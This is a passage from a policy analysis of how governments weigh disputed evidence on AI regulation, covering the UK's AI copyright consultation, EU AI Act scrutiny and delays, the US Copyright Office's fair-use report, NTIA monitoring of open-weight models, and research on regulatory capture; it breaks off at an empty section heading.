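Scrutiny bodies give officials a second opinion on their own estimates. The British copyright proposals went to the Regulatory Policy Committee before the consultation opened in December 2024. In its 2026 assessment, the UK government confirmed that the committee had reviewed the options assessment but did not give the committee's conclusions. The committee can give a Red rating, so its review does not imply approval.

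The published summary shows how little evidence there was to review. In the Intellectual Property Office's *Annex*, officials rated the overall effect of their preferred option, an exception with an opt-out, as "positive" without putting a monetary value on any of its effects. They said that a 2021 consultation had produced almost no quantitative evidence, and that most of what they presented was anecdotal.

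The positive rating depended partly on the assumption that rights holders' licensing revenue would not fall. Elsewhere in the same document, officials wrote that they were uncertain whether the option would raise or lower that revenue. The government acknowledged this uncertainty and asked respondents for better data, but it had already chosen a preferred option. By March 2026 it no longer preferred any option.

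The cost estimate was also very rough. Officials thought setting up the opt-out could cost "millions of pounds" in total. The UK has about 265,000 creative businesses, so if the total were £10 million, each would spend about £38, or an hour and a half of work at £25 an hour. A photographer with 20 years of pictures online could easily need longer. If the average business needed a full day, at £200, the total would be £53 million.

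The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the AI Act twice. Both opinions appear in the Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021). The first, after a meeting in December 2020, was negative. The Board found that officials had not clearly shown the costs for the kinds of AI they wanted to regulate, or whether those costs would keep small firms out of the market. It also told them to assess the risk that developers would build some high-risk systems outside Europe, and to give more weight to minority views from the consultation.

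In March 2021 the Board gave a positive opinion, although officials still had not justified their cost figures or named the sources. The Board asked them to explain where and why their costs differed from those in the supporting study by CEPS. Outsiders attacked this weakness after the Commission published the proposal that April. The positive opinion therefore allowed the proposal to go ahead without guaranteeing that anyone had checked the costs.

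More recently, the Board reviewed the Cloud and AI Development Act, a plan to expand Europe's computing capacity and rely less on foreign providers. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records three opinions in about five months:

1. The first was negative. The Board called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible" and asked for modelling that others could verify.
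2. The second was also negative. Officials admitted that they had chosen some assumptions arbitrarily, such as how much market share European providers would gain. The Board found that these assumptions appeared to drive the results.
3. The third was positive. The Board noted improvements, but still wanted the total to reflect the cost of moving data and software to new providers.

In this case, the proposal came from officials who wanted to help European industry, and they seem to have overestimated the benefits. The Board found the problem by reading the model, without access to company records, but it could not supply better numbers. If the true market share or licence fee is a company secret, someone has to get it from the company.

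### Compelling disclosure and protecting secrets

Governments can fill gaps in the evidence by using statutory information powers, which make it an offence or a finable breach to refuse to answer or to give false information. These powers also discourage exaggeration, because a developer that overstates its costs in reply to a formal demand risks a fine, whereas in a consultation it would normally risk only embarrassment.

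The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments in AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. A study that takes a year could inform a major law but would finish too late for a ten-week consultation.

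The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for misleading answers. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But these powers exist to enforce the Act, so officials could not use them just to find out what a future rule would cost.

The UK considered similar powers as part of its option to strengthen copyright. Developers would have published summaries of their training data, and a public body could have demanded more detail. The government warned that this might require a new regulator, and it didn't know who would pay for one. It also thought developers might delay or withhold products if they had to reveal valuable secrets, and that listing every copyrighted work in a training dataset might be impossible.

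Officials can keep these costs down by asking fewer companies narrower questions. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether developers could afford licences, and asks for their British revenue and current spending on data. If each answer takes 100 hours at £60 an hour, the ten largest developers would spend £60,000 in total. If all of Britain's nearly 6,000 AI firms answered, the total would be about £36 million, and most of them would have little to add.

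Letting companies submit information confidentially removes one of their reasons for refusing to provide it. A developer might be willing to show a regulator its full list of sources if it had to publish only a summary.

An ordinary consultation gives confidential evidence much weaker protection. The Intellectual Property Office told respondents that it would consider confidentiality requests case by case, so a company couldn't be sure in advance that a commercially sensitive spreadsheet would stay private.

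Critics cannot correct confidential evidence. A publisher might recognise that a developer's claimed licence price is three times the market rate, but only if she sees the figure. British courts have also quashed a decision that relied on an undisclosed analysis.

Officials can reduce the problem by publishing totals or ranges, but if two developers account for nearly all the revenue, each can subtract its own figure from the total and work out the other's. Officials can also publish the switching value. For example, the government could state that its preferred option would fail if licences cost more than £80 million a year, and that the confidential figures were below this. Publishers could then present evidence that the true cost was higher without seeing a developer's contracts.

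### Giving an outside evaluator access

Officials can't answer some questions from documents alone. To find out how quickly AI is improving inside a company, they need someone who can examine its models, data and research. Official statistics don't cover that progress.

A company's own claim about its progress would be hard to interpret, because it might exaggerate to attract investors or understate to avoid regulation. An outside evaluator that sells no AI and takes no money from the company has neither of these motives.

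But the evaluator may not be free to publish everything it finds. Suppose a developer lets a non-profit organisation study its models and records, but redacts some of the evidence from the published report, saying it would help rivals. That could be a good reason, but a company would also want to redact evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The evaluator's conclusion would still deserve more weight than an unsupported statement from the company. But other experts couldn't repeat the analysis, and an official who relied on it would largely be trusting the evaluator's judgement.

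She can decide how far to trust such an assessment by asking about the terms of access:

- Did the evaluator choose which data and staff to examine, or did the company?
- Could the company delay publication or change the conclusions?
- Could the evaluator say publicly that a redaction had made the report misleading?
- Would the evaluator lose access after a critical report?

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next project has some reason to soften its findings on the current one, even if the developer never makes a threat. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, but the government would need enough specialists to use it, and many of them work for the companies they would be evaluating.

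A government could also ask to see the redacted evidence. A small team of officials with security clearance could read the full version, check whether it supported the evaluator's conclusion, and tell ministers how much that conclusion depended on the redacted material, while keeping the details from rival developers. Even with a reliable measurement of how fast AI is improving, they would still need another source to estimate what a particular rule would cost or prevent.

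## Deciding when the evidence is disputed or missing

Ministers often have to decide on an AI rule while important facts are disputed. They can wait for better evidence, act without it, or publish a finding that explains how officials judged the conflicting claims. The British government chose to wait on AI and copyright, the European Commission acted quickly to delay parts of the AI Act, and the US Copyright Office published a finding on AI training.

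### Waiting: the UK copyright decision

British governments have been consulting on AI and copyright since 2021. In June 2022 ministers proposed to let anyone mine copyright works for any purpose. They later dropped the plan and asked developers and rights holders to agree a voluntary code, but the two sides could not.

In December 2024 a new government announced that "the status quo cannot continue" and named its preferred solution, a text and data mining exception that rights holders could opt out of. Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill while officials were still working through the consultation responses. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose which copyright works they used. AI founders and investors wrote that this would seriously threaten Britain's chance of leading in AI. The government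 defeated the amendments but accepted a compromise. Section 135 of the 2025 Act required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment of all four options in the consultation, and section 136 required them to report on subjects such as transparency, licensing and enforcement, both by March 2026.

Parliament set a deadline for evidence but none for a decision, and it gave officials no new power to demand figures from developers or publishers.

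Ministers changed their position before the deadline. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they called it a "mistake" to have expressed a preference so early and described the change as a "genuine reset moment". When a government names a preferred option, respondents can test a specific plan more thoroughly than a list of possibilities. In this case, though, the government lost trust because many creators concluded that ministers had already decided.

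On 18 March 2026 the UK government published its report and dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option without choosing another. The accompanying impact assessment, which the government called "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits", put no monetary value on any option. The culture department had commissioned a separate study to estimate those values.

The government said its evidence was "limited and uncertain". Officials did not know whether changing the law would attract significant investment, or how much the country would gain if it did. They were also unsure how copyright affects businesses that use AI, or what an exception would do to licence fees. More than 70 AI copyright cases had reportedly begun in American courts, the EU was reviewing its transparency rules, and developers were signing more licences. The government proposed to gather more evidence and watch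 these developments before changing the law.

A good argument for waiting is that an exception would cost British rights holders much more if American courts began to require licences. But ministers can answer only some of their questions from the events they were waiting for.

| Awaited evidence | What it could settle | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| American court rulings | Whether developers can keep training in the US without licences | Whether they would train in Britain under an exception |
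| Getty's appeal against Stability AI | Whether supplying a foreign-trained model in Britain can infringe copyright | Whether training in Britain needs a licence |
| The EU's transparency rules | What disclosure costs, and whether rights holders use it | How developers would react to a separate British duty |
| New licensing deals | Which kinds of work developers pay for | The prices, while the contracts stay confidential |

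Getty has dropped its claim about training, so the Court of Appeal cannot settle whether training infringes copyright. Pinsent Masons makes this point in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. An official who recommends waiting should first list the events she is waiting for and the questions each could answer. If none would answer the most important question, she needs to commission the evidence herself.

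### The Lords committee's "poor bet"

Twelve days before the government reported, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached a firmer conclusion from much the same evidence. It said that sacrificing creative capacity for speculative gains from AI would be "a poor bet". It compared the AI sector's contribution of about £12 billion a year with the creative industries' £124 billion. The committee urged ministers to rule out the opt-out exception immediately and to make a final decision on the whole subject within 12 months.

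These totals do not show whether an exception would bring a net economic gain. If it raised the AI sector's output by 10%, the gain would be £1.2 billion, and a fall of about 1% in the creative industries' output would cancel it out. The committee had no reliable estimate of either percentage.

The committee was also stricter with the industry's evidence than with that of creators. It rejected the industry's investment forecasts as unconvincing but accepted that creators were already suffering harm, relying largely on claims from creators' organisations. The Association of Photographers reported that 58% of the photographers surveyed had lost work to generative AI, and the Society of Authors reported that it had reduced the earnings of 86% of authors. Even if these figures are right, they measure the effect of generative AI as a whole. Developers trained most of the models abroad and would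 go on selling them in Britain whether or not the government adopted an exception. To judge an exception, officials need to know how much extra harm it would cause, mainly through lost licence fees.

The committee can still defend its conclusion by arguing that whoever wants to change the law should have to show that the change would help. This rule is reasonable when the change would be hard to undo.

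The committee also reasoned that technology companies would not be asking for a new exception if they believed existing law allowed commercial training. It concluded that they wanted to weaken copyright to reduce the risk of losing in court.

techUK came close to conceding the first part when it replied to the committee, because it explained that British law currently permits such mining only in limited circumstances, chiefly non-commercial research. But a request for legal certainty reveals less about a company's beliefs than the committee suggests. Suppose a developer could lose £200 million in a copyright case. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, its expected loss is £40 million, and if it thinks it has a 20% chance, its expected loss is £160 million. It has a strong reason to ask for an exception either way.

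The same inference would count against rights holders. They told the committee that existing law was "absolutely clear", yet many of them supported amendments to reinforce it. Their support does not show that they thought the law was against them, because they wanted better enforcement and more certainty. Some developers may want certainty too.

techUK's main reply was about the rest of the world. It complained that the committee had not wanted to hear about other countries' approaches, and predicted that developers would keep training in the US, so that American courts would in effect settle the law. This is a strong objection to any claim that British copyright law can stop training abroad. techUK's claim that American law is clearer is much weaker, given the number of unresolved cases there. It also gave no new evidence about how many developers would train in Britain if the law changed.

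### Who gains from the delay

Both sides said that delay was hurting them. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the Lords committee that many image-generation companies, when offered a licence, had decided to wait for the consultation's result. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association accused the government of creating uncertainty that developers were exploiting. The trade body techUK complained in *A reset, not a retreat, on AI copyright* (2026) that the stalled debate would hold back AI while other countries moved ahead. The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that the government had backed none of its four options after five years of consultation.

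These complaints can all be true, because delay affects each group differently. A large developer that trains in the US and sells in Britain loses very little, since it keeps its British customers and pays for training data only when it chooses to. A British start-up that wants to train a model at home still needs licences. A photographer is better off than she would be under a new exception, but worse off than if Parliament had made developers disclose what they copied.

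Waiting therefore favours large foreign developers over British start-ups, even though the government never chose that outcome. Officials should tell ministers who gains from waiting, as they would for any other option.

Officials could test the claim that delay has stalled licensing by counting the deals that British rights holders signed before and after December 2024, then comparing the trend with similar countries where no consultation was pending. The government reported in March that the licensing market was still growing. That doesn't refute the complaint, because the market might have grown faster without the uncertainty. A few witnesses thought waiting was right. Alina Trapova, a lecturer in intellectual property law, urged the committee to "slow down" in such an emotive area.

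In March 2026 ministers did promise some action in the meantime. They announced a consultation that summer on digital replicas, which imitate a person's voice or appearance, an interim report in the autumn on labelling AI-generated content, and a review of how creators can control their work online (SCL, *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, 2026). These measures respond to real complaints, but none would show whether an exception would attract investment.

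Little had been settled by the autumn. In May the government told the Lords committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright law (Berry Smith, *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*). The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, was pleased that ministers no longer preferred the opt-out exception (quoted in Wired-Gov, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). In July Britain got its first Cabinet-level AI minister, but the announcement did not mention intellectual property (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*). Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data and collected more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of its review.

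On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and digital policy, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would launch the digital replicas consultation it had promised for the summer. Her letter came 22 months after ministers named their preferred option. If ministers keep to the Lords committee's timetable, they have until March 2027 to make a final decision.

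### Acting without a full assessment: the EU's AI omnibus

The European Commission's digital omnibus of November 2025 included one urgent change to the AI Act, a delay to the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them.

The proposal rested on the staff working document with the 44-response survey, not on an impact assessment. The Commission defended skipping the assessment by arguing that its amendments to the AI Act were targeted and technical, so there were no real policy options to compare. It had also run a call for evidence, consulted a panel of small firms and held "reality checks", meetings at which companies and others describe how rules work in practice. It was short of time as well. Negotiators for the European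 Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026, less than three months before the duties would have started.

The deadline was a good reason to hurry. Even an excellent assessment, if published in September 2026, would have come too late for companies that had already spent money complying without standards. But the standards bodies were originally due to finish by April 2025, so the Commission had known about the problem for months before it made its proposal. It could have started a short assessment of the delay that spring.

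The Commission could also have proposed a shorter delay, a delay only for the duties that depended on missing standards, or keeping the starting date but suspending fines for the first year. Officials did not need precise cost estimates to compare these options by setting out which companies and members of the public would gain or lose from each.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee EU privacy law, supported simplification in a joint opinion in January 2026 but warned against weakening people's rights. They wanted to keep the duty to register systems that companies had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. In March the Council also supported keeping it. The choice was easy for lawmakers once they could see that the Commission expected removing the duty to save companies only about €100 per registration.

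The delay itself is much harder to judge. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin stay exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore gives companies another 16 months to launch products, such as recruitment tools, that may stay outside the rules for years. Officials who counted only the protection lost during those months would underestimate the total loss.

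### The Ombudsman's three cases

The three cases in which the European Ombudsman found maladministration concerned urgent proposals on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy, not AI. One is known as the "Omnibus" case, but it concerned a different omnibus from the one on AI.

The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had called all three proposals urgent for very different reasons, including its leaders' political priorities and farmers' protests. She observed that this approach would let the Commission treat almost any situation as urgent. In the sustainability case, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft. She also found that the Commission had kept poor records of who approved the shortcuts and why, and had been late to publish the documents that replaced impact assessments.

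The Commission promised to record each exemption and publish its reasons, and to consult those affected even when it was in a hurry. The Ombudsman welcomed these commitments when she closed the cases in June 2026, but she still had several doubts:

- The Commission had promised to record requests for exemptions that come from its departments. In the three cases, the requests had come from senior officials and the political leadership.
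- It planned to rely mainly on calls for evidence, which take place before officials have worked out their options. The Ombudsman thought people should also be able to comment on the option that officials preferred.
- The three-month deadline for publishing an analysis could be too late, since lawmakers sometimes pass an urgent law within a few months.

The AI omnibus compares well on the last point because the Commission published its working document alongside the proposal, so critics could check the savings figures before lawmakers reached agreement.

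The organisations that brought the complaints also said that reality checks usually include only company representatives. An official who relies on such meetings may hear in detail what a duty costs an AI developer, but nothing from the job applicants or patients it protects. The organisations suggested that whenever the Commission skips an impact assessment, it should list the information that is missing as a result. Officials could write such a list in an afternoon, and lawmakers would then know which parts of a proposal nobody had tested.

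### Publishing a finding: the US Copyright Office

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, asked the public for comments on AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training*, which examines whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work.

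The Office expected some AI training to be fair use, such as research that does not compete with the works it copies. But it thought developers probably go beyond fair use when they copy vast numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with those works, especially if they obtained the copies illegally.

Developers had told the Office that licensing could never work at the scale AI needs, because a model learns from billions of items and nobody can find all the owners. The Office checked this claim against the market and found voluntary licences in areas such as news, music and stock photography, but it accepted that licensing might be impractical for some kinds of work. Its conclusion therefore depends on whether developers can get licences. If they can, or probably soon could, unlicensed copying does more harm to the market and is less likely to be fair. If the obstacles to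 licensing can't be overcome, there are no licence fees to lose, and the argument for fair use is stronger.

The developers' claim was probably true in some areas, but existing contracts contradicted it in others. The Office separated these areas instead of dismissing the claim because developers would profit from it or accepting it for every kind of work. Officials elsewhere could use the same approach.

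The Office also rejected the argument that AI training resembles human learning. The Lords committee quotes the Office's answer that the comparison "rests on a faulty premise", because people remember works imperfectly, while developers make perfect copies and build models that create competing works at "superhuman speed and scale".

The Office dealt less thoroughly with competitiveness. Some developers had warned that a duty to license would hand leadership in AI to other countries. The Office replied that America would do best by supporting both its technology and its creative industries, and that licensing could help to achieve this. That is a reasonable hope but, like the developers' warning, it was unproven. The Office did not estimate how much licences would cost developers or whether any of them would move abroad.

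The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention, and considering targeted measures if the market clearly failed for a particular kind of work. It was therefore willing to wait on legislation, though it gave a view on existing law.

Publishing its finding left the Office open to contradiction, which soon came. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, on the evidence before them, that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained their models. (Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had copied from pirate libraries.) Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm to the authors. They disagreed about another of the Office's arguments, that AI output could flood the market and reduce sales of human work. One rejected it, while the other thought it could win many cases but found that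 the authors suing Meta had offered little evidence for it. The disagreement showed officials which parts of the argument needed better evidence.

There was a political risk too. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared. An appeals court let her return that September while her lawsuit continued.

### Monitoring: the NTIA report on open-weight models

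Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that the models consist of, so anyone can download, run and change them. In 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the White House on technology policy, whether the government should restrict this practice. Some respondents warned that criminals could remove the models' safeguards. Others, including companies that publish open models, argued that openness helps research and competition.

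In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the NTIA compared the risks of open models with those people already face from closed models and ordinary internet searches. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if models crossed them. It wanted officials to track, among other things, how far open models lagged behind the best closed ones, because this gap shows how long the government has to prepare before anyone can download a dangerous capability.

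This was a better plan for waiting than the British one because it described what officials should watch and how they might respond. Its main weakness was that it left the thresholds for later. The report also depended on an administration that was about to change. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged companies to publish open-weight models. The Action Plan did call on a government testing centre to study risks from the most advanced models, and the centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. Some monitoring therefore continued, but the Action Plan set no level of risk at which the government would consider restrictions.

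### Comparing a wrong decision with a late one

Ministers can use a calculation to compare acting now with waiting. Suppose a new duty for AI developers has a 60% chance of bringing net benefits of £50 million a year and a 40% chance of causing a net loss of £40 million a year. Evidence that would settle the question should arrive in two years. The table shows the average result over ten years, without discounting.

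| Decision | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never reconsider | 10 × (60% × £50m − 40% × £40m) | £140 million |
| Wait two years, then act only if the evidence is good | 8 × 60% × £50m | £240 million |
| Act now, then repeal after two years if the evidence is bad | 2 × £14m + £240m | £268 million, less the cost of any repeal |

In this example, acting first and repealing if necessary is worth £28 million more than waiting, because on average the duty does some good in its first two years. But there is a 40% chance that ministers will have to repeal it, so waiting would be better if repeal cost more than £70 million, for instance because developers had spent that much on systems they no longer needed.

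The calculation also assumes that a future government would repeal a harmful duty. By then, some companies may be selling compliance services and campaign groups may be defending the duty. If there is more than about a 22% chance that a harmful duty would survive, ministers should wait even if repeal costs nothing.

The case for waiting also depends on whether the evidence will arrive. If ministers would otherwise wait indefinitely, waiting is better than acting permanently only when the evidence has at least a 58% chance of arriving on time. A government that has been consulting for five years should probably not assume the chance is that high unless someone is now collecting the missing data.

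### Choosing steps that can be undone

A copyright exception would be hard to reverse. If Parliament repealed it after three years, developers would have to stop making new copies in Britain, but they would already have trained models on the old ones. They would have little reason to pay for licences to works they had already used. The British government therefore had a stronger reason to wait on an exception than on transparency. It could ask the ten largest developers to disclose their sources confidentially to a regulator for one year, and end the trial if it proved useless. Publishing those sources would be harder to undo, because any trade secrets revealed would remain public.

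Waiting can have irreversible effects too. A government that decides to monitor open-weight models can change its policy at any time, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It would need to act before the release of the first model too dangerous to publish. For that reason, the NTIA wanted officials to watch closed models, which usually gain new capabilities first.

### Setting triggers and review dates

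A promise to "keep the matter under review" does not commit a government to anything. A commitment to reconsider a policy is more useful if it specifies what evidence is needed, who will collect it and by when, what result would change the policy, and what happens if the evidence does not arrive. For example, British ministers could announce that they would reconsider a copyright exception if an official survey found by June 2027 that at least 5% of AI developers had cancelled a training project in Britain because of copyright. Otherwise, existing law would stay.

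Officials should avoid tying a rule's start date to an event that an interested party controls. The Commission's omnibus proposal would have started the high-risk duties six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with a final date in case they never were. This sensibly linked the duties to the problem that had justified the delay, but companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, so some of the people who could slow the work would have benefited from slowing it. Parliament and the Council replaced the trigger with fixed dates, December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same problem.

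The default decision when evidence is missing matters because whoever benefits from it has a reason to withhold evidence. If developers escape a transparency duty when there is no cost data, they gain by keeping their data private. The government can reverse this incentive by announcing that the duty will start in a year unless developers show that it would cost more than a stated amount. The EU does something similar with chemicals under the principle of "no data, no market", which requires companies to supply safety information before they can sell a substance in quantity. This approach would be unfair to small developers that couldn't afford to collect the data, so officials might exempt small firms or pay for the research.

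A review date is weaker than a trigger but easier to agree on. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. If nobody acts on such a review, the rule continues. With a sunset clause, the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, which puts more pressure on its supporters to produce evidence. A sunset clause also gives companies a reason to delay complying, in the hope that the rule will lapse.

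### Giving written reasons for rejecting a claim

If an official publishes her reasons for rejecting an important claim, its author can correct her when she is wrong. Suppose a trade body puts the cost of a disclosure duty at £90 million a year. She might publish this response:

> The trade body estimates a cost of £90 million a year. We used £30 million, because its survey covered only companies with more than 500 employees and we found that smaller firms hold far less training data. We would raise our estimate if the trade body sent timesheets from at least 20 smaller firms showing higher costs. We would still recommend the duty at any cost below £55 million.

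The trade body now knows what evidence to send, and that proving a cost of £40 million would not change the recommendation. If the department had written only that it had "carefully considered all responses", the trade body could have done little except repeat its claim.

Officials owe the same explanation to creators and campaign groups. If a musicians' society predicts from a survey that its members will lose a quarter of their income, and the department leaves this out of its estimate, the society should be able to find out whether officials doubted the survey, thought the loss would happen anyway, or could not put a value on it. The society would need to respond differently to each reason, and in the last case the loss may be real and large even though the department's total excludes it.

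## Judging afterwards whether evidence or pressure shaped the decision

After a government decides, journalists, parliamentary committees and disappointed respondents often want to know whether it followed the best evidence or the strongest lobby. They can compare the drafts, the submissions, the government's stated reasons and its meeting records, but they cannot observe officials' thinking directly.

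### Following a change through the records

An outsider should first compare the proposal with the final text, one duty at a time. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey argues for comparing individual obligations rather than whole documents, because those are what companies have to obey. The title states the main finding for American rules, which means that change is normal. Measuring how much of the wording changed can also mislead, since adding one digit can extend a deadline from 30 days to 300.

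The next step is to match the changes to submissions. If a final rule repeats a company's unusual phrase, that is much better evidence of influence than if it grants a request that dozens of people made. *DOCKET* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 cases in which an American agency had changed or added a provision and a comment dealt with the same subject. A language model sorted the cases:

| What the agency did | Share of cases |
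|---|---|
| Adopted specific wording from the comment | 13.8% |
| Met the concern in its own words | 15.8% |
| Changed the provision with no sign of the comment's influence | 35.0% |
| Rejected the comment's suggestion | 35.4% |

A human checker agreed with 80% of the labels in the first row, which would lower that share to about 11%, before counting any cases the model missed. The sample also excluded unchanged provisions, so the share for all comments is probably lower.

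The government's stated reasons help show what shaped a decision if they name the evidence that changed officials' minds. The length of a reply is a poor guide to whether a comment had any influence. In *When Will They Listen?*, which studied economically important rules, Shapiro found that comments about a rule's legal basis got the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time for requests that only sought clearer wording, and much less often for requests for a different policy.

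Meeting records show who had access, and the White House office that reviews American rules (OIRA) publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* describes a study by Haeder and Yackee that found rules changed more during this review when interest groups lobbied more. The Center, which campaigns for stronger regulation, did its own count and found that 65% of the people at these meetings came from regulated industries and 12% from public interest groups. It also found that rules with meetings were 29% more likely to change. Controversial rules attract both meetings and changes, so the 29% figure does not show that the meetings caused the changes.

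All these methods can miss influence that came before the first draft. In *Ex Parte*, a 2012 study of American rules, Susan Webb Yackee found that private contacts between lobbyists and officials sometimes shaped proposals before the public saw them. She also found suggestive evidence that such contacts helped stop some rules altogether, which outsiders can't detect by comparing drafts if no draft was written.

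### Why a match does not prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough that critics could prove it wrong.
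2. That the policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry acted deliberately to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A rule that matches an industry's wishes does not by itself meet any of these requirements. The industry may have been right, or officials may have made a mistake that happened to help it. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so an investigator who looks for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter adds in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, that an agency may simply be representing people it is supposed to represent.

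Proof of intent is also not enough to show that pressure shaped a decision. In 1892 the American lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as evidence that the railways captured the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only that one lawyer predicted they would. A leaked strategy paper from an AI company would have the same limitation.

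Suppose a developer opposes a reporting duty, and the duty disappears from the final rule. In one case, the developer sent timesheets showing that the duty would cost four times the official estimate, and officials checked them and recalculated. In another, the company's chief executive met the minister, and officials deleted the duty the next day with no new evidence on file. The final rule would be identical in both cases, so to tell which had happened, an investigator would need the dated drafts, the meeting notes and the analysis that officials had at each stage. It would also help to know whether officials had refused the same request from a less powerful respondent with equally good evidence.

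Capture also varies in strength. If lobbying cut a rule's net benefits from £100 million to £60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule. They would call it strong if the public would be better off without the rule, or if the government needed to replace the policy and the agency completely. Evidence of weak capture is therefore usually a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it.

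The first requirement causes the most disagreement. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that an agency's policy be measured against the purpose of the law it is applying. This could work for an agency, but not for a legislature that is rewriting the law. Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that whether people see capture depends on their definitions, their values and what they assume would otherwise have happened.

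Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave them all the same definition of capture, but groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that it had occurred. An interested party's accusation of capture therefore needs the same checks as its cost estimates.

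### How the studies of American comments fit together

Early research found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) challenged this after examining over 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

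Newer studies suggest that comments have less influence than earlier work implied. Love found, for example, that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments changed nothing in the binding text. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) studied individual duties in environmental rules, using 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings. Agencies revised 69.0% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

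That gap could mean that comments cause changes, or that controversial rules attract many comments and need many revisions anyway. To separate the two explanations, Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were still about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed duties, but the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 2.9, so there may be no effect. Opposition also made little difference. Agencies revised 62.3% of the duties that drew an opposing comment and 68.3% of those that drew a supporting one. Most revisions were to duties that nobody had commented on.

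A single rule could produce all of these seemingly contradictory results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule contains 100 duties and commenters discuss 20 of them. The agency revises 14 of those 20 (70%) and 41 of the other 80 (51%), so about three-quarters of its revisions concern duties that nobody discussed. The agency cites 60 comments when explaining the rule, and it makes the change requested in 20 of them, 15 of which came from businesses. Businesses therefore had much more success than anyone else, even though two-thirds of the cited comments led to no change and most revisions had nothing to do with comments.

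The studies also cover different years and agencies, and none can measure whether the successful comments deserved to succeed. If businesses win more often because they send better data, the agency may be doing its job, and the remaining problem is that other people can't afford to produce such data.

Two studies come closer to separating evidence from pressure. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) looked at comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the US financial markets regulator between 2010 and 2022. The regulator was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. This is encouraging, although the study counted citations in the final rules, not changes to them. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* found little evidence that mass public campaigns help lobbying coalitions succeed, but coalitions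 with more members of Congress did better. Political pressure may therefore work through allies in Congress even when an agency gives no extra weight to a powerful member's comments.

Nobody has yet done this kind of study for American AI rules, mainly because there are so few. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence in AI comments had any effect, because many of the proposals and requests they studied have not led to regulation.

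### Matching industry requests to the EU's digital omnibus

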